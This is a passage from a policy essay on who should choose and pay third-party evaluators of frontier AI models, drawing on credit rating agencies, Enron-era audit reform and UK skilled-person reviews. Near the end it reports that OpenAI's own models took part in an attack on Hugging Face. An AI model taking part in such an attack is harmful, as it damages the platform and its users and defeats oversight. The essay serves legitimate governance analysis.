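Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, came closer to testing the reason. They used 672 mostly European deals from 1999 to 2011 to test whether agencies gave better grades to issuers that brought them more business. Several agencies often rated the same deal, so the sample had 1,404 deal-agency pairs. They converted each deal's grades into the extra interest that investors typically demanded for such grades. When an issuer's business with an agency was one standard deviation larger, this figure was lower by 41% of the sample average.

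The comparison controlled for loan quality and for lasting differences between issuers, so a bank's general reputation or skill can't easily explain the result. As the theory predicts, the favours were larger for complicated deals and during the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Efing and Hau also quote a Justice Department lawsuit about how this may have worked inside S&P. It alleges that a 2004 memorandum gave the staff who managed client relationships a role in discussing rating criteria.

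Cause and effect could run the other way, with issuers taking more business to agencies that were already lenient. That would mean the agencies were not catering to issuers, but letting companies choose their own assessors would still be a concern.

As with Accenture, assessment fees may not be the only source of pressure. In 2015 Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from other services. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes revenue from such other services as a continuing conflict.

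### Did reputation keep the agencies honest?

The agencies usually argue that they depend on investors' trust. If bonds that an agency rated AAA kept defaulting, its ratings would soon be worthless. Some evidence supports this argument. Covitz and Harrison, cited by Becker and Milbourn, studied Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest.

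The issuer-pays model had also been in use for more than thirty years before the mortgage crash, and the crash had other causes. Agencies and investors may have been too optimistic about house prices and about how many borrowers would default at once. Some mortgage applications were fraudulent, and some rating software contained errors. S&P's president told Congress that virtually no one had seen the crisis coming. The SEC examined more than two million emails, and Griffin and Tang acknowledge that the evidence of mishandling was mainly limited to a few embarrassing ones.

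These causes probably explain much of the damage. But a general fall in house prices can't explain why agencies favoured the issuers that gave them more business. The lack of incriminating emails is weak evidence against bias, because analysts who believed their lenient ratings would not have written any.

In a defence of issuer-pays, the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that even among mortgage products and CDOs, higher grades went with lower default rates over ten years. So the agencies ranked the products in roughly the right order. But a fund that can buy only AAA bonds needs to know how safe AAA is, and an agency can inflate every grade without changing the order.

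Reputation also disciplines agencies slowly. Companies often sell bonds that mature ten or twenty years later, so an analyst may have left the agency long before anyone can judge the rating. Lawsuits didn't make up for this delay. Bolton and colleagues note that agencies won most of the cases against them, partly by arguing that ratings were free speech.

It is less clear whether competition helps. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher and less informative grades. In one test of how well the grades predicted default, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only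 2.2 times as likely when it was high. They suggest that agencies protect their reputations less carefully when competition reduces their future profits.

However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence is too divided to justify assuming that more AI evaluators would raise or lower standards.

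Competition from an agency that investors pay looks more promising. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) studied what S&P did after Egan-Jones, which charges investors, began rating the same companies. Although issuers still paid S&P, its grades across 588 companies became about three times as responsive to changes in credit risk, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the research. S&P seems to have reacted only when Egan-Jones's grade was lower than S&P's, as one would expect if S&P feared looking lenient.

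Egan-Jones's own ratings aren't clearly better, though. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones with the three big agencies and found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Since issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, something besides the source of the money must affect the quality of ratings. S&P might still do worse without Egan-Jones to contradict it. An older study by Cornaggia and Cornaggia supports investor payment. It found that Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, was more accurate than Moody's and changed its ratings sooner.

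Investors have their own reasons to want inflated grades. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. A generous grade helps an investor buy such bonds while setting aside less capital than the rules would otherwise require. Donors to AI evaluators can also prefer certain results. A foundation worried about AI, for example, may find alarming results more interesting than dull ones.

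### The attempt to take away the issuer's choice

After the crash, Congress considered having someone other than the issuer choose the rating agency. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required the SEC to study such a system for the first ratings of structured products. Supporters wanted to stop issuers from choosing who rated their products, though issuers might still have paid for the ratings.

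The SEC published its study in December 2012. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the study discussed three options: assigning agencies to products, amending an existing rule that lets agencies the issuer didn't hire see the information behind a product, and changing how agencies earn their fees. It recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the options.

The law left the SEC to decide whether a new system was necessary or appropriate, and the SEC doesn't appear to have created one. The big agencies still used the issuer-pays model in 2025, and there is no sign that it has become less common in 2026. The model survived a financial crisis that many people blamed on inflated ratings, so a ban on AI developers paying their evaluators might need more political support than a few embarrassing safety reports could generate.

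### How far AI evaluation resembles credit rating

AI evaluation most closely resembles the rating of structured products. A few large banks issued many of these products, so an agency could lose a lot of business by annoying one client. AI likewise has only a few frontier developers and a few specialized evaluators. Models are also complex enough for honest evaluators to disagree, and most readers of a report have to take its conclusion on trust, like Bolton's trusting investors.

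Unlike credit ratings, AI evaluations have no common scale, so a developer can't ask three evaluators for a top grade and publish the best offer. It can still shop more quietly, by choosing an evaluator whose methods are likely to produce favorable results or by leaving an unflattering test out of a system card. The lack of a common scale would also make it hard for researchers to measure how lenient evaluators are. Griffin and Tang could compare the agency's grades with its model's results because both used the same scale, and later downgrades gave them a further check. An AI evaluator's mistake may never come to light, so concern for reputation may restrain evaluators even less than it did rating agencies.

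A favourable evaluation also doesn't give an AI developer access to buyers in the way that an investment-grade rating does for a bond issuer. No general rule bars pension funds, or anyone else, from using a model that an evaluator hasn't approved. Developers therefore have less to gain from pressing for a particular verdict than bond issuers had. That could change if governments made a model's release depend on a favourable report.

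Not all evaluators take fees, and the studies of rating agencies are of little help with those that refuse them, such as METR. The studies are more relevant to paid evaluators such as Accenture. Mählmann's finding about long relationships might apply to both, since even an unpaid evaluator may want to be invited back.

Credit ratings also suggest that a ban on payment might have limited effect. S&P and Moody's rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, because they can work from public accounts. Becker and Milbourn say this is why ratings shopping matters much less in that market. But the issuer of a structured product can avoid a rating by withholding the information an agency needs. A developer could avoid an assessment of an unreleased model in the same way, even if the law banned all payments.

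## The view that an independent committee should choose and pay: company auditors

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so auditors have much the same conflict of interest as rating agencies. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but gave a committee of each company's independent directors, rather than its management, the power to choose the auditor, set its fee and dismiss it. In AI, this remedy would allow a developer to pay its evaluators as long as the executives whose work they check had none of those powers.

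### The case for a committee

Supporters can point out that the fee is the company's money, not management's, and that the company's shareholders need accurate accounts. The SEC argued in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) that auditors who see management as their employer may have too little reason to raise concerns. Executives may face pressure to meet the market's short-term expectations, especially if their pay depends on the share price. An auditor hired by independent directors has less to lose by annoying executives.

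A committee also has practical advantages. The company can afford the work, so nobody has to find donors or set up a central pool, and directors can order staff to cooperate with the evaluator.

The argument is weaker for AI in one respect. Shareholders lose money when accounts are false, and directors have a duty to protect them. Most of the people a dangerous model might harm own no shares in its developer. Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors have a duty to consider more than shareholders' interests, but generally only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

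### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounting that hid large losses. In a set of deals called the Raptors, Enron claimed to have protected its investments through separate entities, but those entities' main asset was a claim on Enron's own stock. Within a year, Enron had used the Raptors to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its accounts.

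Andersen had helped to design these deals and billed about $1.3 million for the work. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, around $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. An auditor who objected to the Raptors would have been criticizing colleagues' work and putting both fees at risk.

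Management could also influence who worked on the audit. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron account. Enron's directors told the Senate investigators they hadn't known about it.

Enron had an audit committee. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, chaired it for more than ten years. The committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year, and directors regularly gave the auditors a chance to speak without management in the room. But none of the members the investigators interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known auditors to admit that they were too close to management, he replied that they "would not last very long if they did that".

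Some of Enron's directors were close to management themselves. Most of the outside directors had financial ties to the company, and one, John Urquhart, received $493,914 for consulting in 2000 on top of his director's pay.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that audit committees hire and fire the auditor, and that auditors stop consulting for the companies they audit. These changes would have weakened management's influence over Andersen. But they may not have made the auditors speak up, since the auditors already had private meetings with directors and didn't voice their doubts there.

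### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Three weeks after the Senate report, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law. Its section 301 added requirements for audit committees to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as section 10A(m). Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that doesn't meet them.

The most important requirement, section 10A(m)(2), makes the committee "directly responsible" for the auditor's appointment, compensation and oversight. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which also settles disagreements between the auditor and management about financial reporting. The SEC clarified that the committee has the power to dismiss the auditor and approve all audit fees and terms. Shareholders may still vote on the choice of auditor, but any recommendation to them must come from the committee.

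Under Section 10A(m)(3), committee members must be directors. They can't accept consulting, advisory or similar fees from the company beyond their pay as directors, and they can't be affiliates, such as people who control the company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Listing standards relating to audit committees* extends the fee ban to payments to a member's spouse, or to a law firm, bank or consultancy where the member is a partner or executive. A director who isn't an executive and owns up to 10% of the voting shares doesn't count as controlling the company, so a member can still own a lot of stock.

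The next three clauses give the committee its own sources of information, advice and money. Section 10A(m)(4) requires it to have a procedure for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. Section 10A(m)(5) lets it hire its own lawyers and other advisers. Section 10A(m)(6) requires the company to pay the auditor and advisers what the committee considers appropriate. The SEC asked whether to limit these sums, but set no limit after nearly everyone who commented opposed one. It also required companies to cover the committee's ordinary administrative expenses, so that management couldn't hamper the committee by refusing to pay them.

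Other parts of section 10A restrict consulting. An auditor can't also keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets or run its internal auditing. The committee must approve other services, such as tax advice, in advance, and the company must disclose the approval to investors. Minor work is exempt if nobody recognized it as a separate service at the time and such work makes up no more than 5% of the auditor's revenue from the company that year.

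Familiarity and job offers can also compromise an auditor. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must therefore leave that client after five years, although their firm can stay. Congress didn't require companies to change audit firms, which the U.S. Code calls "mandatory rotation", but it ordered a study of the idea. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or finance chief within a year, a cooling-off rule bars their old firm from doing the next audit.

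Section 10A(k) has received less attention than these rules but could be especially useful in AI. It requires the auditor to tell the committee about any alternative accounting treatments it discussed with management, what difference they would make and which one the auditor preferred. The committee can then see where management's preference prevailed over the auditor's. U.S. Code section 7233 bars a firm from issuing the audit report if it breaks this rule or the rules on consulting, rotation and cooling-off.

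An auditor that discovers lawbreaking may have to report it to the SEC if the directors don't. Under section 10A(b), which dates from 1995, the auditor must first make sure the audit committee knows. If the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts and the company fails to deal with it, the auditor may have to make a formal report to the board, which then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its report within another business day, even if it resigns. Private parties can't sue the auditor over what it writes in this report.

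Companies must also explain a change of auditor. They have four business days to report a resignation or dismissal, according to an SEC statement quoted by Securities Lawyer 101, a legal website. The law firm Perkins Coie (2023) says the company must disclose whether its committee or board approved the change, and whether it had serious disagreements with the auditor in the past two years. Under SEC guidance (2008), the company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the stated reasons. If the auditor declines, the company should disclose that too.

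European rules also limit how long a company can keep the same audit firm. Since 2016, EU law has generally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can extend this to twenty years if the company invites competing bids, or to twenty-four if two firms share the audit. When a company changes firms, its audit committee must usually propose at least two candidates and say which it prefers. Britain similarly requires competitive bidding at least every ten years and a new firm at least every twenty. At the 350 largest companies on the London market, only the audit committee can negotiate the audit's fee and scope. Rotation makes each client less valuable to the auditor in the long run, but each new firm has to learn the client's business.

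### A mandate for an AI safety committee

Some developers, such as OpenAI, already have a safety committee, but Enron's experience suggests a committee needs specific powers. A developer could write those powers into its bylaws, or a legislature could require them. The threat of delisting wouldn't be enough, because it works only on listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that many frontier developers were still private.

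The table adapts the rules for auditors to AI evaluation. Its time limits are illustrative.

| Decision | Who would make it | How management could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | The committee's own adviser proposes at least two evaluators | Claim that only one candidate meets the security requirements |
| Contract | The committee's chair signs, with access terms included | Supply an outdated model or answer questions slowly |
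| Budget | The committee sets fees and computing power every three years | Say that no computing power is available before the launch |
| First sight of the full report | The committee, after which management has a week to correct errors | Learn the results during testing and press for changes to the draft |
| Dismissal | The committee alone, which tells a regulator within four business days | Make the work so difficult that the evaluator leaves |

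With so few evaluators to choose from, it matters a great deal who draws up the shortlist. If the developer's safety team suggests one evaluator and the committee approves it, management has effectively made the choice. An adviser who works only for the committee could look for alternatives and meet them without executives present. Management might have a good reason to object to a candidate, such as poor security, but it should have to put any objection in writing. The committee could then check whether management objects mainly to evaluators that have embarrassed it.

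The contract would need more detail about access than an auditor's does. It should list the models the evaluator will test, including internal ones, and specify whether the evaluator can test them with their safeguards removed. It should also set deadlines for engineers to answer questions. If they miss one, the evaluator can report a breach of contract to the committee instead of asking a favour of the people whose work it is assessing.

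Setting the budget every three years would separate it from any particular launch. Otherwise management could ask for a cheaper, quicker evaluation whenever a release was running late. The budget should include computing power, because control over fees would have little effect on an evaluator like METR, which takes no fee but uses free tokens. The committee would also need a reserve for unexpected problems. Holding back a fifth of a $9 million budget, for example, would leave $1.8 million for follow-up tests.

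But longer contracts also give the evaluator more to lose at renewal. The evaluator in the earlier example would stand to lose $3 million at each decision instead of $1 million, so it might be bold in the first year and cautious in the third. The committee could rule out renewal, as Moore and colleagues proposed for auditors. That would be hard in AI because evaluators specialize, SecureBio in biological risks and Apollo in deception, so a committee may have only one or two good candidates for a particular job. Rotating the lead staff would be difficult too, since Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo had only about 15 to 20 employees.

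The committee should see the full report before management can ask for changes to it. Executives could then correct mistakes, and their comments would go on the record. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, in which readers can see how the auditor responded to the company's objections. But management would often know the main results already, because an evaluator that finds an urgent flaw should tell the engineers immediately.

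A version of section 10A(k) would help here by requiring the evaluator to tell the committee which test settings management had suggested, which ones the evaluator had preferred and how much the choice affected the results. If an executive persuaded the evaluator to give the model less time on a hacking task, for example, the directors would find out.

When an evaluator leaves, the committee should tell a regulator why and include a letter from the evaluator saying whether it agrees. This should apply even if the evaluator left by choice or the committee didn't renew its contract. A public letter could have explained, for instance, why Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6.

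The evaluator would also need permission to contact the regulator directly if the company ignored a serious danger. Section 10A(b) could serve as a template, including its protection from lawsuits, but auditors use it to report illegal acts. An AI model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law, so the contract would have to define what the evaluator should report.

The ban on consulting is harder to copy. Rules like those for auditors might force Apollo to choose between assessing OpenAI's systems and helping to fix them. Separating the two jobs could make models less safe, because the people who find a flaw often know best how to fix it. Brundage and colleagues point out that penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, often work with the client over several rounds of repairs. A committee could let evaluators help with repairs but hire somebody else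 to check the final result.

Even a committee with all these powers would depend on management. The SEC acknowledged that audit committees have to rely on management for some of their information. Safety committees might rely on it even more, since directors may not know that a new internal model exists until someone tells them. Chief executives also often influence who joins the board, which usually chooses the members of its committees.

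Auditors also have leverage that AI evaluators lack. A listed company must file audited accounts, so it is in serious trouble if its auditor refuses to sign them. If a developer can release a model without an outside report, management can launch before the evaluator has finished. The committee would therefore need the power to delay a release until it has read the report.

### Proposals that borrow from auditing

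*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, adapts many of these ideas to AI. It compares a system card to a company's financial statements, and a developer's safety and security measures to the internal controls that keep accounts accurate. An auditor would check whether the developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet outside standards.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is roughly the best that outside assessors do now, and the fourth would let them rule out significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and recommend that the leading developers reach the second soon. They think the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

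They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the developers they audit, and auditing organizations to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI evaluators would struggle to stay below those levels. Even an evaluator with five developers paying equal fees, and no other income, would get 20% of its fees from each.

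Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to keep auditors honest, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and take away the credentials of those who did it badly. It could catch a lenient evaluator regardless of who had hired that evaluator. But the PCAOB's own inspections have repeatedly found careless audits and too much box-ticking, so inspection doesn't guarantee good work.

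Brundage and colleagues borrow much from financial auditing, but none of their eight recommendations adopts its practice of having a board committee appoint the auditor. They do want the board to receive the full report. They argue that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The possible sources of payment they list are insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes sectors and levies on the industry. They don't recommend any of them over the others because there is little evidence about how well each works.

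They are most interested in insurers and regulators. An insurer that covers a developer loses money if the auditor misses a serious risk, so it has good reason to want the truth. But the same proposal notes that some insurers have begun to exclude harms from AI. An insurer has no financial reason to look for a danger that its policy doesn't cover, and few policies would cover a global catastrophe.

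Brundage and colleagues object to letting the company choose, but they don't distinguish between management and independent directors. Supporters of committees think this distinction is crucial because directors don't have a product launch to defend. Critics can reply that directors still serve a company that profits from a favourable report.

### Can a committee work without settled standards?

Financial auditors compare accounts with detailed rules, so even a director with little accounting knowledge can ask whether the accounts comply. But Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) write in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that because no law in Japan specifically requires AI audits, the auditor has to plan the purpose, scope and timing of each one. The parties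 also have to agree on what "fairness" means before anyone can test for it.

This could leave a committee choosing between evaluators without understanding how they differ. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a hacking task on each attempt. An evaluator that gives it ten independent attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and one that gives it a hundred has an 87% chance. Both can honestly report what they saw. Management's experts will know which evaluator is more likely to produce a reassuring report, and can recommend it to the directors as the cheaper option.

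But accounting standards weren't settled either when regulators first encouraged audit committees. The SEC had announced its programme for developing more uniform standards only in 1937, according to its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). In its accounts for that year, the drug company McKesson & Robbins reported assets of $87 million, of which about $20 million didn't exist. Auditors at the time generally didn't watch companies count their stock. After the fraud came to light in 1938, the profession tightened its procedures, and in 1940 the SEC recommended that companies set up audit committees of directors who weren't executives.

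This precedent has limits. Congress didn't make committees responsible for hiring auditors until 2002, when accountants already had a vast body of rules. Those rules still left room for judgment and mistakes. Andersen approved the accounting for Enron's Raptors, then changed its mind in September 2001. The next month, Enron took a $710 million charge against earnings and reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

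A lack of standards is also a reason not to let management choose the evaluator. When evaluators can defend many different methods, as with ratings of complex bonds, whoever picks the evaluator has more influence over the result. A committee that doesn't understand the methods may choose badly, but management may understand them well enough to choose the most lenient.

The committee could make up for some of this by setting its own standards before testing begins. The evaluator would file a plan stating the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the result that would count as dangerous. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering plans in advance, though they also want auditors to be free to investigate surprises. If the evaluator later made the test easier to pass, the committee could ask why. Most directors would need a technical adviser to judge the original plan. An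 independent one may be hard to find, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it.

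## The view that a public authority should choose while the firm pays: skilled-person reviews

Directors on a safety committee may be independent of management, but they still serve the developer, and regulators and the public have to trust them to hire a good evaluator. Under the third remedy, the developer still pays, but the public authority that will use the report chooses the evaluator, or can at least veto the developer's choice.

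Supporters argue that an authority has no product to sell, so it has less reason than a company director to hope for good news. An evaluator that wanted more work would have to impress the authority instead of the developer. Taxpayers also wouldn't have to pay for checks on some of the world's richest companies.

A veto gives the authority much less influence than choosing the evaluator itself. Suppose ten competent evaluators differ only in strictness, from number one, the most lenient, to number ten. If the authority vetoes the three most lenient, a developer that wants an easy report hires number four. If the authority instead picked at random from all ten, it would get someone stricter than number four 60% of the time, and no evaluator could win work by being lenient. Under the veto, evaluators have a reason to be just strict enough to avoid being vetoed.

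British financial regulation uses both methods.

### How a section 166 review works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British banks, insurers and other financial firms behave. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets it get a report on a firm from an outside expert, known as a skilled person. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, the regulator can do this when it is concerned about a firm's activities or wants further analysis. It doesn't have to prove wrongdoing first.

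The FCA sets the scope of every review. A bank with poor checks on money laundering therefore can't steer the reviewer towards the one branch where the checks work well.

The FCA then decides whether the firm or the FCA itself will appoint the reviewer. If the firm does, it proposes a candidate for the FCA to approve or reject, and signs the contract. Under a power added by the Financial Services Act 2012, the FCA can instead appoint the reviewer and sign the contract itself. When it does, it uses a panel of suppliers covering 12 subject areas, invites bids where appropriate, and compares the candidates' technical ability, resources, conflicts of interest and commercial terms. A firm that makes its own appointment can choose from the panel but doesn't have to.

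During the review, the firm and outsiders who have provided services to it, such as its auditor, must help the reviewer. The FCA can ask a court to enforce the outsiders' duty. FCA rules also require the firm to let the reviewer speak to the regulator directly. Similar rights would help an AI evaluator that is waiting for a developer's engineers to answer its questions.

The FCA is less strict about drafts. It normally expects the firm to have a chance to comment in writing before the reviewer submits the report. Management may therefore learn what the reviewer thinks before the regulator does, and can press for changes.

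The firm pays whether it or the FCA appoints the reviewer. The FCA commissioned 31 reviews in the year to March 2026 and appointed the reviewer in five of them (16%), according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. From April to June 2026 it commissioned eight more and left all eight appointments to the firms. So the FCA can choose the reviewer but mostly relies on its veto. One reason may be the extra work of making the appointment itself, which requires the FCA to follow public procurement law.

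Eleven reviewers carried out all 31 reviews. That is a larger pool of reviewers than AI has, but many of them are consultancies and accountants that also sell other services to financial firms. A reviewer appointed by the FCA may still hope to win the firm it reviews as a client later.

The 19 reviews that finished that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million, but costs varied widely. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) puts the total for three insurance reviews at about £625,000, or about £210,000 each, so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million. A frontier developer could easily afford either amount.

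No one appears to have published a comparison of the reports from the two routes, so we can't tell from these figures whether reviewers are tougher when the FCA appoints them. We can learn more from individual cases about how such reviews can fail.

### The RBS review and the fight to publish it

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had a unit called the Global Restructuring Group for business customers in financial trouble. In November 2013 Lawrence Tomlinson, a businessman advising the government, accused it of pushing viable companies into distress to profit from them. RBS hired the law firm Clifford Chance to investigate the central accusation, and in April 2014 the firm reported that it had found no evidence of systematic fraud.

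The FCA had meanwhile commissioned a section 166 review from Promontory, a consultancy for financial firms. Promontory also didn't find that RBS had set out to push healthy businesses into the unit. But it was asked a broader question, and it found that the unit had mistreated many of its customers. The two reports differed largely because the FCA, rather than the bank, had set the scope of the second one.

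Promontory finished the review in September 2016, 32 months after the FCA announced it. The FCA published a short summary that November and a longer one in October 2017, but not the report itself. The FCA argued that the law restricted its use of confidential information and that publication could be unfair to the people the report criticized. Parts of the report leaked to the BBC. The House of Commons Treasury Committee then obtained the full report and published it in February 2018, relying on Parliament's legal protections.

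The failure here was in publication, which a public authority controlled. The bank's former customers had to wait more than four years from the start of the review to read the findings in full. The review did work for the regulator that commissioned it, which received a critical report.

For AI, this means appointing an evaluator and informing the public are separate jobs. An authority might have good reasons to keep some results secret, but it might also want to hide that it had missed a danger for years.

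### The American foreclosure review

In 2010 it emerged that American mortgage companies were repossessing homes with documents that their staff had signed without checking. In April 2011 federal regulators ordered 14 of these companies to hire independent consultants to search foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 for borrowers who had lost money because of the companies' errors. The companies chose and paid the consultants, but the regulators had to approve the consultants and their terms of engagement.

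The consultants had earned about $2 billion by January 2013, when the regulators ended most of the reviews early. Promontory, which worked for three of the banks, reportedly earned more than $900 million. Ten companies instead agreed to an $8.5 billion settlement, and others joined later. Regulators divided the cash by broad categories of borrower because the consultants hadn't finished working out which borrowers had been harmed and how.

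The most obvious failure was budget control. The consultants earned more when they worked more hours, and neither the companies nor the regulators kept costs down. A bank would normally drop such a slow and expensive supplier, but it could hardly drop a reviewer its regulator had ordered it to hire.

The regulators' power over the scope of the reviews also failed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2013 that the regulators' guidance was too broad and that they had done too little to check that different consultants were treating similar borrowers alike. Critics also objected, fairly, that the banks had picked their own reviewers, but a regulator that picked better reviewers and gave them the same vague instructions might have had much the same trouble.

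An authority that appoints AI evaluators would need to agree on a price and a finishing date as well as a method. Otherwise, a developer could end up paying for open-ended testing and would have good reason to ask the authority to stop it.

### How PwC changed its report

Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ had routed payments through New York for customers in countries under American sanctions, such as Iran. It hired the accounting firm PwC to review those payments, and in 2008 it gave PwC's report to regulators.

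During the review, PwC learned that the bank had instructed staff to leave out details that would have identified such payments. An early draft of the report said that PwC would have used a different approach if it had known this from the start. According to New York's Department of Financial Services, the bank and its lawyers pressed PwC to remove that statement. The final version said instead that the instructions hadn't affected the completeness of the data.

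In August 2014 PwC agreed to pay the department $25 million, and its regulatory advisory unit accepted a two-year ban on some consulting work for banks that the department supervised. PwC said that its report had disclosed the relevant facts and that the case involved a single job from years earlier. The bank paid another $315 million that November.

The bank was able to remove material from PwC's final report, and its power to choose and pay its reviewer made it harder for PwC to resist. The regulators received what looked like an independent report and couldn't see what the bank had removed. A year later Promontory reached a $15 million settlement with the same department over its work for another bank, Standard Chartered, and accepted that some of that work had not met the department's requirements.

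The department was able to punish PwC because the drafts survived, but doing so took six years, and by then the report had long since served its purpose. An authority overseeing AI could get the same information much sooner by requiring evaluators to submit every draft the developer has seen, along with the developer's comments. This would work even if the developer had chosen the evaluator.

### Proposals to let an authority choose AI evaluators

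Some researchers proposed taking the choice of evaluator away from AI companies well before the current wave of evaluations. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 American auditing schemes, covering subjects from nursing homes to organic food. In all nine schemes with private auditors, the audited organization chose and paid them. In the other four, the auditors were public officials, and a regulator chose and paid them. None of the 13 had a regulator choose a private auditor at the company's expense, as happens under section 166 when the FCA makes the appointment. A similar American law would therefore have few domestic precedents.

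Raji and colleagues argue that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. They cite studies in which car owners who could choose their inspector went to lenient ones, and a trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when paid from a common pool. They also point to two companies that sold AI hiring tools. Pymetrics helped decide which questions its auditors would ask, and HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and handled publicity for the results.

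Some of their evidence also counts against an authority that keeps appointing the same evaluator. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before. Having a regulator choose the auditor doesn't prevent this, so Raji and colleagues want an oversight board to consider whether auditors should rotate. The board would also set standards, punish auditors who broke them, and decide whether auditors could sell other services to the companies they audit.

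The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closer to a working plan by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and collect industry fees to fund the system. A developer would then have no say in who audited it. But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that feared a strict auditor could presumably stay out, unless Congress or its customers gave it a strong reason to join.

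### What current laws and pledges require

The strongest existing power is in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer has to provide access or risk a fine. The Act doesn't make the developer pay these experts, so the cost presumably falls on the Commission. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2026.

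This power is meant for cases where the Commission needs more information or suspects a serious risk. For routine evaluations, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice it published in July 2025. Developers that follow the code generally have to use qualified external evaluators for their riskiest models, but they choose the evaluators themselves. They can go without external evaluators if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

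California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves even more to the developer. Large developers don't have to hire outside evaluators, but they must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved before a new model's release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 after amendments brought it close to SB 53, doesn't provide for appointing evaluators either, but it creates an office to oversee large developers within the Department of Financial Services, the department that caught PwC.

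In September 2026 California passed two more laws that affect which evaluators a developer can hire. SB 813 sets up what Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls a voluntary framework, under which a state agency will designate independent verification organizations. AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by January 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), only registered auditors will then be able to carry out a "covered AI audit".

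That term means an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 813 also included assessments against an advanced safety standard. The final definition may therefore exclude tests of whether a model can help make a weapon, in which case an unregistered evaluator could still carry them out.

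A register excludes the worst candidates, much as the FCA's veto does, but it still lets a developer pick the most lenient remaining candidate. It also doesn't fund investigations. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reproduces a report that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's own models took part. Under a rule like section 166, OpenAI would have to cover such costs whether or not it liked the investigator, so the credits would no longer be a favour.

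The White House has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

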